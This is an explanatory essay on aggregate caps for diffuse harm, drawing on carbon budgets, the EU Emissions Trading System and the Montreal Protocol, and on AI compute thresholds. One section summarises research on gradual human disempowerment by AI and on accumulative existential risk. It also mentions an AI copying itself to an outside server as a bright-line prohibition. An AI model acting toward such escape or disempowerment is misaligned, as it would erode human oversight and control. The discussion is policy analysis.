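# Aggregate caps as limits on diffuse AI risk

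## What an aggregate cap is and why it is proposed for diffuse harm

An aggregate cap limits the total amount of an activity across everyone who takes part in it, rather than limiting any single act. Governments use such caps against diffuse harm, which arises from many small contributions and which nobody can trace to any one of them. Climate law, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances and fisheries law all rely on aggregate caps. Caps could in principle also apply to artificial intelligence (AI), by limiting the total computation used for the most capable models or the share of critical decisions that people hand over to AI systems.

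In a simple example, 100 firms each discharge one unit of waste a year into a lake. The lake can absorb 60 units a year, and above that the fish die. One unit does no damage, so no firm does anything wrong taken by itself, but together they discharge 100 units and the fish die. If one firm stops discharging, it bears the whole cost of stopping, but the total falls only to 99 units and the fish still die.

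Suppose the regulator bans any discharge above five units. No firm discharges that much, so the ban has no effect. The regulator could tighten the limit to 0.6 units per firm, and 100 firms would then discharge exactly 60. But a limit per firm doesn't restrict the number of firms. If fifty more open, the lake receives 150 × 0.6 = 90 units even though every firm complies. An existing firm could also discharge more by splitting into two companies. A cap on the total would hold discharges to 60 units in both cases. With 150 firms, though, the average share would drop to 0.4, and somebody would have to decide which firms discharge less.

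### The parts of a cap

Any cap of this kind has five parts, and the lake needs all of them.

- A unit, so that contributions can go into one sum. If one firm discharges mercury and another soap, the regulator needs a rate of conversion before "60" means anything.
- A ceiling, which scientists may derive from what the lake can bear, or which the parties may simply bargain over.
- A division into shares. The regulator can give every firm the same allowance (a right to a stated amount), auction the allowances, or hand them out in proportion to a baseline, meaning each firm's past discharge. Some systems let firms trade them.
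- Accounting: meters, reports and inspections. It has to reach everyone who matters, because a firm that moves its pipe to an unmetered stream feeding the same lake has lowered the recorded total and nothing else. Economists call such movement leakage.
- A response to a breach, such as a fine, a deduction from next year's allowance or closure.

Each of these parts can fail even if the others work. A well-chosen ceiling is useless if no firm knows its share of it, and even exact shares achieve little unless someone measures how much each firm uses.

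### Yearly flows and running totals

The cap can limit the yearly flow or the running total, and the right choice depends on how fast the harm fades. Let E be the amount all firms together discharge each year, S the amount in the lake after that year's discharge, and d the fraction of the waste in the lake that clears before the next discharge. Then S in any year equals (1 − d) times the previous year's S, plus E. If E stays constant, S settles at E/d.

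If the fish die when S exceeds 60, a lake that clears everything each year (d = 1) can take 60 units a year indefinitely, as in the case above. If it clears half, the most it can safely take is 30 units a year. If it clears nothing, any constant flow will eventually kill the fish, so the only sensible ceiling is 60 units in total. One hundred firms would use that up in a little over seven months.

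It is hard to decide whether a cap on AI should limit yearly activity or an accumulated total. Computation itself does not accumulate from year to year, but trained models persist, and so do the habits and staffing decisions that organisations build around them. A yearly limit on AI activity could therefore be met every year while the thing it was supposed to protect continued to erode.

### Bright lines and what they miss

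A bright line is a limit stated so plainly that observers can agree whether someone has crossed it. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a bright line, unlike a duty to drive with due care. Lawmakers set the number beforehand, a device can measure the driver's speed, and nobody needs to judge the driver's intentions to decide whether they broke the limit. A bright line can still be in the wrong place, such as a speed limit that is far too high.

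Many of the bright lines that people suggest for AI prohibit single acts, such as an AI system launching a weapon on its own authority or copying itself to an outside server. One objection is that these prohibitions don't address cumulative harm. A bank can let a model decide loan applications, or a ministry can let one draft its regulations, without crossing any such line, but harm could accumulate once nearly every bank and ministry does so.

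The objection shows that single-act prohibitions leave a gap, but not that they are mistaken. If one firm tips 70 units into the lake in a night, a prohibition on large discharges is the right tool, because an annual account of the total would record the event only after the fish had died. Aggregate limits are also harder to observe directly. An inspector standing beside a pipe can see a five-unit discharge but cannot see which unit is the sixty-first, because the total exists only in the accounts. An aggregate cap is therefore only as clear a limit as those accounts allow.

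### Two accounts of cumulative AI harm

People disagree about whether AI causes harm of this kind at all. The two main accounts differ on how the small steps add up.

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests because they needed human participation to thrive. Once machines can do the work more competitively, that need disappears. Each replacement makes sense to whoever carries it out, and those who hold back lose ground to those who don't, so each replacement adds to the pressure for the next. The pressure also spreads between domains. A government that wanted to protect human work might by then depend on AI for its own administration, and the voters who could demand protection would be getting much of their news and culture from AI. All of this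 could happen without any AI system seizing power or breaking a rule.

The main doubt is whether the process would disempower everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, accepts much of the mechanism but argues that it would not. If wages vanish, income flows to the owners of capital, who are human. Only dozens of people run the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems were aligned, meaning that the systems reliably pursued what these people wanted, they would learn of their coming loss of control in time to coordinate against it. On this view, the convincing versions of the scenario either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. The notes give a rough guess that disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

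How much this weakens the case for a cap depends on which alternative is true. If power ends up with a few people, most of humanity has still lost its influence through a long series of lawful steps, so a limit on the total remains relevant. If misalignment causes the harm, a safety standard for each system addresses the cause more directly. Two further points in the notes count against capping early. A gradual problem leaves time to respond once people understand it better, and handing decisions to well-aligned AI might improve them. The first point depends on the steps being reversible, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

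Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two kinds of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. In "decisive" risk, one very powerful system causes a sudden catastrophe. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, a series of less severe disruptions wears down society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights have weakened most institutions when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and a public that has learned to distrust every source of information resists attempts to restore order. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

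Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but not in total. The comparison holds only partly. Tonnes of carbon dioxide can be added up because they are alike and mix in one atmosphere, but deepfakes, job losses and hacked refrigerators have no common unit, and in her account they do their damage largely by making one another worse. She does not give values for the critical thresholds. She proposes a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. The paper therefore supports the claim that limits on single acts miss some of the risk, but it gives much less support to a ceiling on any particular total.

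Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises the main doubt about Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that both model only feedback that reinforces the risk, and so depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Past technologies met organised resistance and political conflict, and he expects AI to do so too. This slightly overstates Kasirzadeh's position. She allows for temporary recoveries and mentions citizens who resist surveillance, although in her account their resistance provokes more surveillance. But she mostly asserts that society's capacity to correct itself declines, and she leaves modelling that process to future work. Jedlička's point could count against the need for caps, but it could also support them, since a campaign that won a legal ceiling on AI would be an example of the resistance he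 expects.

### Thresholds that apply to one model at a time

Laws and treaty drafts on AI already contain numerical limits on computation, or "compute", that are easily mistaken for aggregate caps. They are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying 3.5 by 7.1. Training compute is the computation that builds a model, and inference compute is the computation that runs it. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) collects estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4 and 6.3 × 10^24 for Llama 3 70B, and criticizes most developers of well-known commercial models for not publishing the figure.

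FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP per second measure its speed. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would limit training to 10^27 FLOP and inference to 10^20 FLOP per second. A system running at the inference limit for a year would perform about 3 × 10^27 operations, or about three times the training limit.

The best-known threshold in force is in the European Union's AI Act. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, following the consolidated text of 27 July 2026). This total covers only one model's training, so two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each both fall below the threshold. The threshold does not prohibit larger models, but their developers must evaluate them, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

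The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP of training compute, for deciding which models count as general-purpose. The guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, so classifying a model still requires judgement. For example, they exclude a model above the threshold if it can only transcribe speech, and they include an unusually versatile model below it.

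In the United States, the usual threshold has been 10^26 operations used in training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, required developers to report on models above it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats such thresholds as an initial filter, an easy way to choose which models to examine more closely.

A compute threshold does not limit how many models can exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Training 165 such models would take at least 1.65 × 10^27 FLOP in total, and the AI Act does not limit that total. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold and that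 it had not committed to doing so. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of developers with extra duties but would still not limit total training compute.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is the proposal closest in name to an aggregate cap. Under this draft treaty, member states would prohibit developing, possessing or using any AI system, civilian or military, above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, they would regulate developers, for instance through audits and risk assessments. A conference in Geneva would review the Moratorium Threshold at least once a year, and Miotti expects both thresholds to fall as better algorithms get more out of the same compute. The estimate above puts GPT-4 at about 22 times the Moratorium Threshold.

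| Limit | Training compute of one model | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti, Danger Threshold | 10^21 FLOP | Regulation |
| European Commission, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | Transparency duties, with exceptions |
| Miotti, Moratorium Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Evaluation, incident reports, security |
| US executive order of 2023 (rescinded) | 10^26 FLOP | Reporting |
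| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | Prohibition |

Miotti's cap is global in that it would bind every state that joined, but it limits the compute used to train each system, not the world's total. A thousand systems trained at just under 10^24 FLOP each would all comply, though together they would use almost 10^27. In the lake example, this would be a ban on large discharges with no limit on the total. Of the five parts of an aggregate cap, the draft has a unit, the beginnings of accounting (states would report where their large concentrations of advanced chips are) and a response to suspected breaches, which states would refer to the United Nations Security Council. It has no ceiling on the total and therefore nothing to divide into shares. This suits its purpose, since Miotti is concerned about a single system that escapes human control.

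## How a warming limit becomes a carbon budget and then allowances

The world's temperature rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide (CO2) that people have ever emitted, so a limit on warming implies a limit on total emissions. Climate scientists call the amount that can still be emitted under that limit the remaining carbon budget. Before the budget can bind anyone, somebody has to divide it among countries, and each country has to divide its share among power stations, factories and other emitters. Some governments have capped their own emitters, but countries have never agreed on how to divide the global budget.

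### Why warming follows the running total

Warming is nearly proportional to total CO2 emissions because opposing effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne of CO2 in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, which by itself would slow warming as emissions add up. But the ocean also takes up CO2 and heat less readily as the total grows, so more of both stays at the surface. *Global Carbon and other Biogeochemical Cycles and Feedbacks*, a chapter of the 2021 assessment by the United Nations' climate science panel (IPCC), attributes much of this near-proportionality to the ocean, where related processes govern the uptake of CO2 and heat.

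A similar balance holds once emissions stop. The ocean keeps absorbing CO2, which cools the surface, but as it warms it also takes up less heat from the air, which warms the surface. The panel's central estimate is that these effects cancel, with a likely range of 0.19 °C either way over half a century. Temperature therefore stays roughly at the level set by total emissions to date, even though land and sea absorb about half of what people emit.

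The best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 emitted warms the world by 0.45 °C, with a likely range of about 0.27 to 0.63 °C. Methane breaks down within decades, so its warming is proportional to yearly emissions rather than total emissions, and the budget has to account for it separately.

### Working out the budget

The IPCC's method comes down to one formula:

B = (L − W − N − Z) / R − F

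B is the remaining budget and L is the temperature limit. W is the warming people have already caused, and N is the further warming expected from gases other than CO2. Z is any warming after CO2 emissions reach net zero, the point at which deliberate removals balance the CO2 people still emit. R is the warming per tonne of CO2. F is a deduction for feedbacks that climate models leave out, such as CO2 from thawing permafrost.

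*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a limit of 1.5 °C above the 1850–1900 average. It uses 1.24 °C for W, the average for 2016–2025, and 0.10 °C for N. With Z at zero, this leaves 1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16 °C. Dividing by 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes gives about 360 billion tonnes. Because W is a ten-year average, this budget starts from the middle of the period, at the end of 2020. Emissions from then to the end of 2025 used up 213 billion tonnes, and feedbacks reduce the budget by another 7 billion. That leaves about 140 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. The published figure is 130 billion, and the difference is due to rounding.

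This budget gives only an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Anyone who wants better odds has to assume that each tonne warms the world more. At 0.63 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the remaining 0.16 °C corresponds to about 250 billion tonnes, and after the same deductions only about 30 billion are left. The full calculation gives these budgets, in billions of tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2026:

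| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5 °C | 1.7 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 340 | 930 | 1,800 |
| 33% | 210 | 650 | 1,310 |
| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
| 83% | 30 | 300 | 690 |

Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) expects the world to use up the 30 billion tonnes during 2026.

The percentages reflect only the uncertainty in R. Forster and colleagues add that the budgets could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller depending on how far countries cut other gases, which is more than the whole even-odds budget for 1.5 °C. Small revisions also matter a lot when so little is left. If scientists lower their estimate of past warming by 0.02 °C, the budget grows by about 44 billion tonnes, or roughly a year of emissions. The latest update included a change of about this size. The previous year's edition also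 gave a budget of 130 billion tonnes, counted from the start of 2025, and the estimate did not fall even though the world then emitted about 42 billion tonnes.

The Global Carbon Project, an international network of researchers, also estimates the carbon budget each year. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, gives the project's newest figures as 150 billion tonnes for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, 510 billion for 1.7 °C and 1,035 billion for 2 °C. The project expects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, and at that rate the 1.5 °C budget would last about three and a half years. Its previous edition put the 1.5 °C budget at 170 billion tonnes from January 2026, which was 40 billion tonnes, or about a year of emissions, more than Forster and colleagues counted from the same date. For 2 °C the two estimates differed by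 only 5 billion tonnes.

The ceiling rests on physics, but its size also depends on choices that people must make first. Allan, Arias and colleagues, in *Frequently Asked Questions*, list among these the warming limit, the acceptable chance of missing it and the expected success in cutting other gases. Accepting a 33% chance of staying within 1.5 °C, instead of a 67% chance, more than doubles the budget.

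Governments will probably exceed that budget, whichever version they prefer. According to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026), the United Nations declared in September that the world would miss the 1.5 °C target within years. Countries could in principle make up for the excess by removing CO2 from the air. They may have to remove slightly more than the excess, because in the models the IPCC reviewed, emitting CO2 raises its concentration a little more than removing the same amount lowers it.

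### Why nobody has divided the global total

The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits countries to keep warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts to stay within 1.5 °C. It does not convert those temperatures into tonnes of carbon dioxide or assign each country a share.

Agreement on how to divide a carbon budget is hard because each rule has a respectable argument behind it, and the choice of rule changes the shares of large countries by a factor of two or three. The United States produces about 13% of the world's fossil CO2 emissions and has about 4% of its people. If governments divided 130 billion tonnes by present emissions, the United States would receive about 17 billion tonnes, compared with a little over 5 billion if they divided it by population. India, with 8% of emissions and nearly 18% of the people, would get about 10 billion tonnes under the first rule and 23 billion under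 the second. Counting past emissions as well would shift the shares further towards poorer countries.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 came closest to dividing a carbon budget among countries. It gave each industrialised country an emissions allowance for 2008–2012, equal to five times a set percentage of its 1990 emissions. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92% could emit 460 million tonnes. Governments negotiated the percentages rather than deriving them from a carbon budget, and they could trade their allowances. Developing countries had no caps, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

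Any aggregate cap needs a baseline and a response to breaches, and Kyoto had weaknesses in both. Russia's target was 100% of its 1990 emissions, but its economy had shrunk after the Soviet Union broke up, so it received a large surplus of allowances that it could sell without cutting emissions. A country that exceeded its cap was supposed to lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allocation for every excess tonne, but this penalty had little effect on a government that refused a target for the next period. Canada, which was far above its cap, withdrew from the protocol.

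Under the Paris Agreement, each country instead writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and submits a new one every five years. Countries must submit pledges and report on progress, but the agreement doesn't oblige them to meet their pledges. This brought in nearly every country, including those that would have refused an imposed cap, but nothing ensures that the pledges add up to the goal. Climate Action Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook for four years* put total emissions under current targets at 53–57 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2030, compared with 27 billion on a path consistent with 1.5 °C. (CO2-equivalent is a unit that converts other greenhouse gases to CO2 at agreed rates.) For 2035, the targets add up to 48–52 billion tonnes, compared with 21 billion on that path.

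### The UK's five-year budgets

Binding caps exist below the global level. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the British government must set a limit, called a carbon budget, on the country's total greenhouse gas emissions for each five-year period, about twelve years before the period begins. The sixth budget, for 2033–2037, allows 965 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, an average of 193 million a year. The five-year period gives the government room for a cold winter or a recession, and the long notice gives investors time to plan. An independent Climate Change Committee advises on the level of each budget and reports to Parliament on progress.

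The budget binds only the government. No household or factory receives a share of the 965 million tonnes, so ministers have to keep within the total through other laws, taxes and subsidies. They face no fine if they fail, but campaigners can take the government to court before it exceeds a budget. In 2022 the High Court in London ruled that the government's net zero strategy did not adequately explain how its policies would meet the budgets, and in 2024 it also ruled against the replacement plan. The judges could order ministers to write a better plan but could not cut emissions themselves.

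### How the EU Emissions Trading System works

The European Union (EU) extends the division to individual plants. Its Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, covers power stations, heavy industry, flights within Europe and, since 2024, large ships. Together these sources produce around 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions. The system has become the usual model for tradable permits, including some proposed for AI compute.

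EU lawmakers first set the cap, which was about 1.39 billion allowances for 2024. One allowance covers one tonne of CO2-equivalent. Under rules adopted in 2023, the cap falls by 4.3% a year until 2027 and by 4.4% from 2028. These are percentages of a fixed historical quantity, not of the previous year's cap, so the number of allowances drops by nearly the same amount every year. If the 4.4% rate continued, the cap would reach zero around 2040. Lawmakers chose these rates to cut covered emissions to 62% below their 2005 level by 2030. As in Britain, they worked from a political target rather than an agreed share of the global carbon budget.

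Governments then auction more than half of the allowances, and industry receives most of the rest free. The free amount depends on a benchmark, which regulators derive from the cleanest 10% of plants making the same product. A plant that makes a million tonnes of a material a year, with a benchmark of 0.7 allowances per tonne, receives 700,000 free allowances however much it emits. If it emits 800,000 tonnes, it must buy another 100,000 allowances at auction or from a firm with a surplus, which would cost €7 million at €70 each. The operator saves €70 for every tonne it avoids emitting, so it will make any cut that costs less than that, while firms whose cuts would cost more will buy allowances instead.

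Throughout the year the operator monitors its emissions under a plan approved by its national regulator. It usually calculates them from the quantity and carbon content of the fuel it burns, though some plants measure them with instruments in the chimney. An accredited outside verifier checks the annual report, which is due by the end of March. By the end of September the operator must surrender one allowance for each tonne it emitted, and the registry cancels those allowances.

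An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays a fine of €100 for each missing tonne, which rises with inflation, and must still surrender the missing allowances. If the plant above failed to buy its 100,000 allowances, it would pay at least €10 million in fines on top of the original €7 million. Requiring the missing allowances as well as the fine protects the cap. With a fine alone, a firm could pay to exceed its share, and total emissions would rise whenever allowances cost more than the fine.

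Firms may also keep unused allowances for later years, so emissions in a single year can exceed that year's cap, but total emissions over time cannot exceed the total allowances issued. This does little harm for CO2, because cumulative emissions matter far more than the year in which a tonne is emitted.

### Too many allowances

The EU's emissions trading system issued too many allowances at first. For the trial period of 2005–2007, national governments proposed their own totals, with poor data on past emissions and strong incentives to be generous to their own industries. In spring 2006, the first verified reports showed that plants had emitted less than their allocations, and the price of an allowance halved within days from about €30. Firms could not carry these allowances into the next period, so the allowances were almost worthless by the end of 2007.

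From 2008 the data were better, but the financial crisis cut industrial output while the number of allowances stayed as planned. Firms also used more than a billion credits from projects abroad in place of allowances. By 2013 the surplus exceeded two billion allowances, more than a year of covered emissions, and the price had dropped below €5. Every participant was complying with the cap, yet it required almost nothing of them. (Whether regulators should fix a price instead of a quantity is a separate question about when caps make sense.)

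The EU first postponed the auction of 900 million allowances, and in 2019 it started a Market Stability Reserve that adjusts supply by rule. Each year the European Commission counts the allowances in circulation. If there are more than about 1.1 billion, it withholds 24% of the allowances in circulation from auctions over the next twelve months. It withholds a smaller amount if there are between 833 million and about 1.1 billion, and the reserve releases allowances if there are fewer than 400 million. At the end of 2024 there were about 1,148 million in circulation, so the Commission withheld about 276 million. In 2023 the EU permanently cancelled about 2.5 billion allowances held in the reserve, which reduced the long-run supply rather than only delaying it. The price of an allowance reached about €100 in February 2023.

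The reserve also helps plant closures reduce total emissions. Suppose a country closes a coal plant that emitted five million tonnes a year. Other firms can buy the five million allowances its owner no longer needs each year, so total emissions stay the same unless somebody removes those allowances. The reserve removes some of them while the surplus is large, but far fewer when the market is tight.

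### How much of the fall the cap caused

Emissions from the covered plants fell by a record of about 16% in 2023 and by roughly another 5% in 2024, to about half their 2005 level. That alone does not prove that the cap works, because over the same years governments subsidised wind and solar power, gas prices changed sharply, and some factories closed. Emissions can also fall where no cap exists. Anews' *Iran war disruption expected to curb global fossil fuel emissions, scientists say* (2026) reported a projected 0.4% fall in worldwide fossil emissions for 2026, which researchers attribute partly to the war's disruption of energy markets.

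Economists therefore compare emitters inside the system with similar ones outside it. In *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, Bayer and Aklin (2020) used sectors outside the system to estimate what the covered sectors would have emitted without it. They found that the system saved about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total emissions in that period. In *The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system on carbon emissions and economic performance*, Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans (2023) compared plants in four countries and found that the system cut emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2025) found that French manufacturers in the system cut emissions by 14–16% relative to similar firms outside it, without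 a detectable loss of output.

These estimates are hard to compare because they cover different emitters and years, but all three point to a real effect that is much smaller than the total fall in emissions. They also come mostly from years of low prices, so they may understate what the cap does now. Firms may have responded even at €5 because they expected the cap to tighten and invested early. The estimates are weakest for electricity, where emissions have fallen most, because nearly every large power station in the EU is in the system and few are left outside for comparison.

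### Leakage and poor offsets

A cap on Europe's emissions can cause leakage, for instance if steelmaking moves to a country without a carbon price. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, found that countries with Kyoto targets cut their domestic emissions by about 7%, but that the emissions from their consumption did not fall, because they imported more carbon-intensive goods. Their data end in 2007, before the Kyoto caps took effect, and cover a period when China's exports grew rapidly, so the effect of the treaty is hard to separate from the effect of that growth.

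Research on the EU system has found less leakage. Colmer and colleagues found no sign that the French firms had moved production to unregulated firms or markets. But exposed industries received most of their allowances free in those years, and prices were low, so firms had little reason to move production. The finding doesn't show what would happen at €100 a tonne with no free allowances.

The EU first tried to limit leakage by giving companies free allowances. This lowers the cost of staying in the EU, but it gives up auction revenue and shields customers from much of the carbon cost. The EU is now replacing free allocation with a border charge. From 2026, importers of cement, steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity become liable for the emissions from making them, and free allocation in these sectors shrinks until it ends in 2034. A foreign company could still send its cleanest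 output to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which would lower the charge without lowering emissions. European exporters also lose their free allowances while competing abroad against firms that pay no carbon price.

Offsets can also let emissions exceed the cap. An offset is a credit for cutting emissions outside the capped area. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, a European firm could pay for a wind farm in India and emit more at home. This leaves the world's total emissions unchanged only if the wind farm would not have been built without the payment. If a firm uses 100 one-tonne credits and only 40 represent real cuts, its extra emissions exceed the cuts by 60 tonnes. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the money, and both buyer and seller gain from overestimating the cuts.

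Factories making a refrigerant could earn so much from credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product, that they had a reason to produce more of the gas. The EU barred those credits from 2013. Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) judged in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* that 85% of the projects they covered were unlikely to deliver additional cuts of the size claimed.

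Defenders of offsets reply that a tonne of emissions avoided in India matters as much as one avoided in Germany and often costs less, and that the mechanism brought money to countries without caps. They favour stricter baselines and independent checks rather than abolishing offsets. The EU has barred firms in its trading system from using international credits since 2021, but its lawmakers have agreed to let a limited number of them count towards the bloc's wider climate target for 2040.

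## How the Montreal Protocol caps national consumption of ozone-depleting substances

The Montreal Protocol sets binding limits for nearly every country, which no climate treaty has done. It covers about a hundred chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, where ozone shields life from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Each country has one cap on how much of these chemicals it makes and another on how much it adds to its own supply. Most of the caps have now fallen to zero.

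### How the accounting works

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. Production means the amount made, minus what the country destroys or uses up as raw material (feedstock) for other chemicals. A country therefore "consumes" a chemical when it adds it to its supply, not when the chemical escapes into the air. A tonne that one country exports to another is subtracted from the exporter's total and added to the importer's, so it counts only once.

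Some chemicals destroy far more ozone per tonne than others, so the Montreal Protocol weights each one by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP). This is the amount of ozone that a tonne of the chemical destroys, divided by the amount that a tonne of CFC-11 destroys. Halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, has an ODP of 10, while HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, has an ODP of 0.055. Countries multiply the quantity of each chemical by its ODP and add up the results within groups of similar chemicals. Each group has its own cap, so a country cannot make up for excess halons by using fewer CFCs.

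Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-141b, a chemical for blowing foam. It destroys 100 tonnes and uses 200 as feedstock, so only 700 tonnes count as production. It also imports 500 tonnes and exports 200, so its consumption is 1,000 tonnes. HCFC-141b has an ozone-depletion potential (ODP) of 0.11, so the weighted total is 110 ODP-tonnes. If the country then replaces 600 of those tonnes with HCFC-22, which belongs to the same group, the total becomes 400 × 0.11 + 600 × 0.055 = 77 ODP-tonnes. The country still consumes 1,000 tonnes, but the weighted total has fallen by 30%.

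The weighted sum is meaningful only for ozone depletion. HCFC-22 traps more heat than HCFC-141b, so the same swap raises the country's total from 725,000 to about 1.4 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent under the treaty's own warming figures. Negotiators faced this problem on a much larger scale when industry replaced CFCs with chemicals that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate.

### Why the cap applies to supply

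CFCs damage the ozone layer once they are emitted, but nobody could have metered those emissions. The chemicals leaked from hundreds of millions of refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam panels, often decades after these were made. Supply was easier to monitor because few factories produced CFCs and customs officers could check shipments at the border. Nearly all of what factories produce eventually escapes unless someone destroys it, so a limit on supply also limits emissions, though with a delay. Such a limit is an input control rather than an output control.

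The chemicals also last a long time in the air, where only about 2% of CFC-11 breaks down each year. In the lake equation, that is a clearance rate of d = 0.02, so a constant yearly flow builds up to fifty times the yearly amount. If countries had only frozen their emissions, the amount in the air would have kept rising for many decades, so the yearly caps had to end at or near zero.

Recycled material doesn't count as production, because it was counted when first made. Chemicals inside finished products don't count either, so a country could import a refrigerator full of CFCs without adding to its consumption. Owners could also keep the equipment they had. Researchers call the chemicals still inside old equipment and foam the "bank". Laboratory work and the fumigation of traded goods with methyl bromide, a pesticide, are also exempt.

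Feedstock is the largest omission. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), a compliance report by the treaty's administrative office, puts feedstock use at about 2.2 million tonnes in 2024. Six countries reported making 179,000 tonnes of CFCs that year, almost all of it for feedstock, although the world's official CFC consumption was slightly below zero. (A negative figure means that countries destroyed or exported more than they made or imported, for instance by burning old stocks.)

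Negotiators exempted feedstock because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that industrial emissions are now slowing the recovery. Even at 0.5%, 2.2 million tonnes of feedstock would release 11,000 tonnes a year, though much of that would be chemicals with a low ozone-depletion potential. The exemption hardly mattered compared with the CFC use of the 1980s, but it matters more now that the capped uses have almost disappeared.

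### Baselines and stepped cuts

For each group of chemicals, the schedule sets a baseline, usually imposes a freeze, and then lowers the limit in steps. Developing countries start later and use later baselines. HCFCs, or hydrochlorofluorocarbons, were early replacements for CFCs that do less damage to ozone. HFCs, or hydrofluorocarbons, do not damage ozone but are strong greenhouse gases.

| Chemicals | Countries | Baseline for consumption | Limit, as a share of the baseline |
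|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Developed | 1986 | 100% from 1989, 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |
| CFCs | Developing | Average of 1995–1997 | 100% from 1999, 50% from 2005, 15% from 2007, zero from 2010 |
| HCFCs | Developed | 1989, plus 2.8% of 1989 CFCs | 100% from 1996, 65% from 2004, 25% from 2010, 10% from 2015, zero from 2020 |
| HCFCs | Developing | Average of 2009–2010 | 100% from 2013, 90% from 2015, 65% from 2020, 32.5% from 2025, zero from 2030 |
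| HFCs | Most developed | Average of 2011–2013, plus 15% of the HCFC baseline | 90% from 2019, 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034, 15% from 2036 |
| HFCs | Most developing | Average of 2020–2022, plus 65% of the HCFC baseline | 100% from 2024, 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040, 20% from 2045 |

The protocol allows small exceptions after a cap reaches zero. Developed countries, for example, may use 0.5% of their HCFC baseline until 2030, mainly to service old equipment.

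These baselines gave the largest allowances to the heaviest past users. Countries have never agreed to divide the carbon budget this way. They probably accepted it for ozone-depleting substances largely because the schedule ends at zero, and a large allowance that disappears within a decade or two is worth much less than a permanent one.

If the baseline years are still in the future, a country can raise its allowance by using more of the chemical before they end. For CFCs, the treaty limited this by setting each developing country's baseline at its actual average consumption or 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower. A country of ten million people could therefore have a baseline of at most 3,000 ODP-tonnes, however much it had used.

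The limits were much weaker at first. The 1987 text required developed countries only to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s. Governments then tightened the schedule repeatedly as scientists reported more damage and industry developed replacements. Mostafa Tolba, the former United Nations environment chief who helped negotiate the treaty, called this approach "start and strengthen", according to *Climate action whose time is here* in The New Indian Express.

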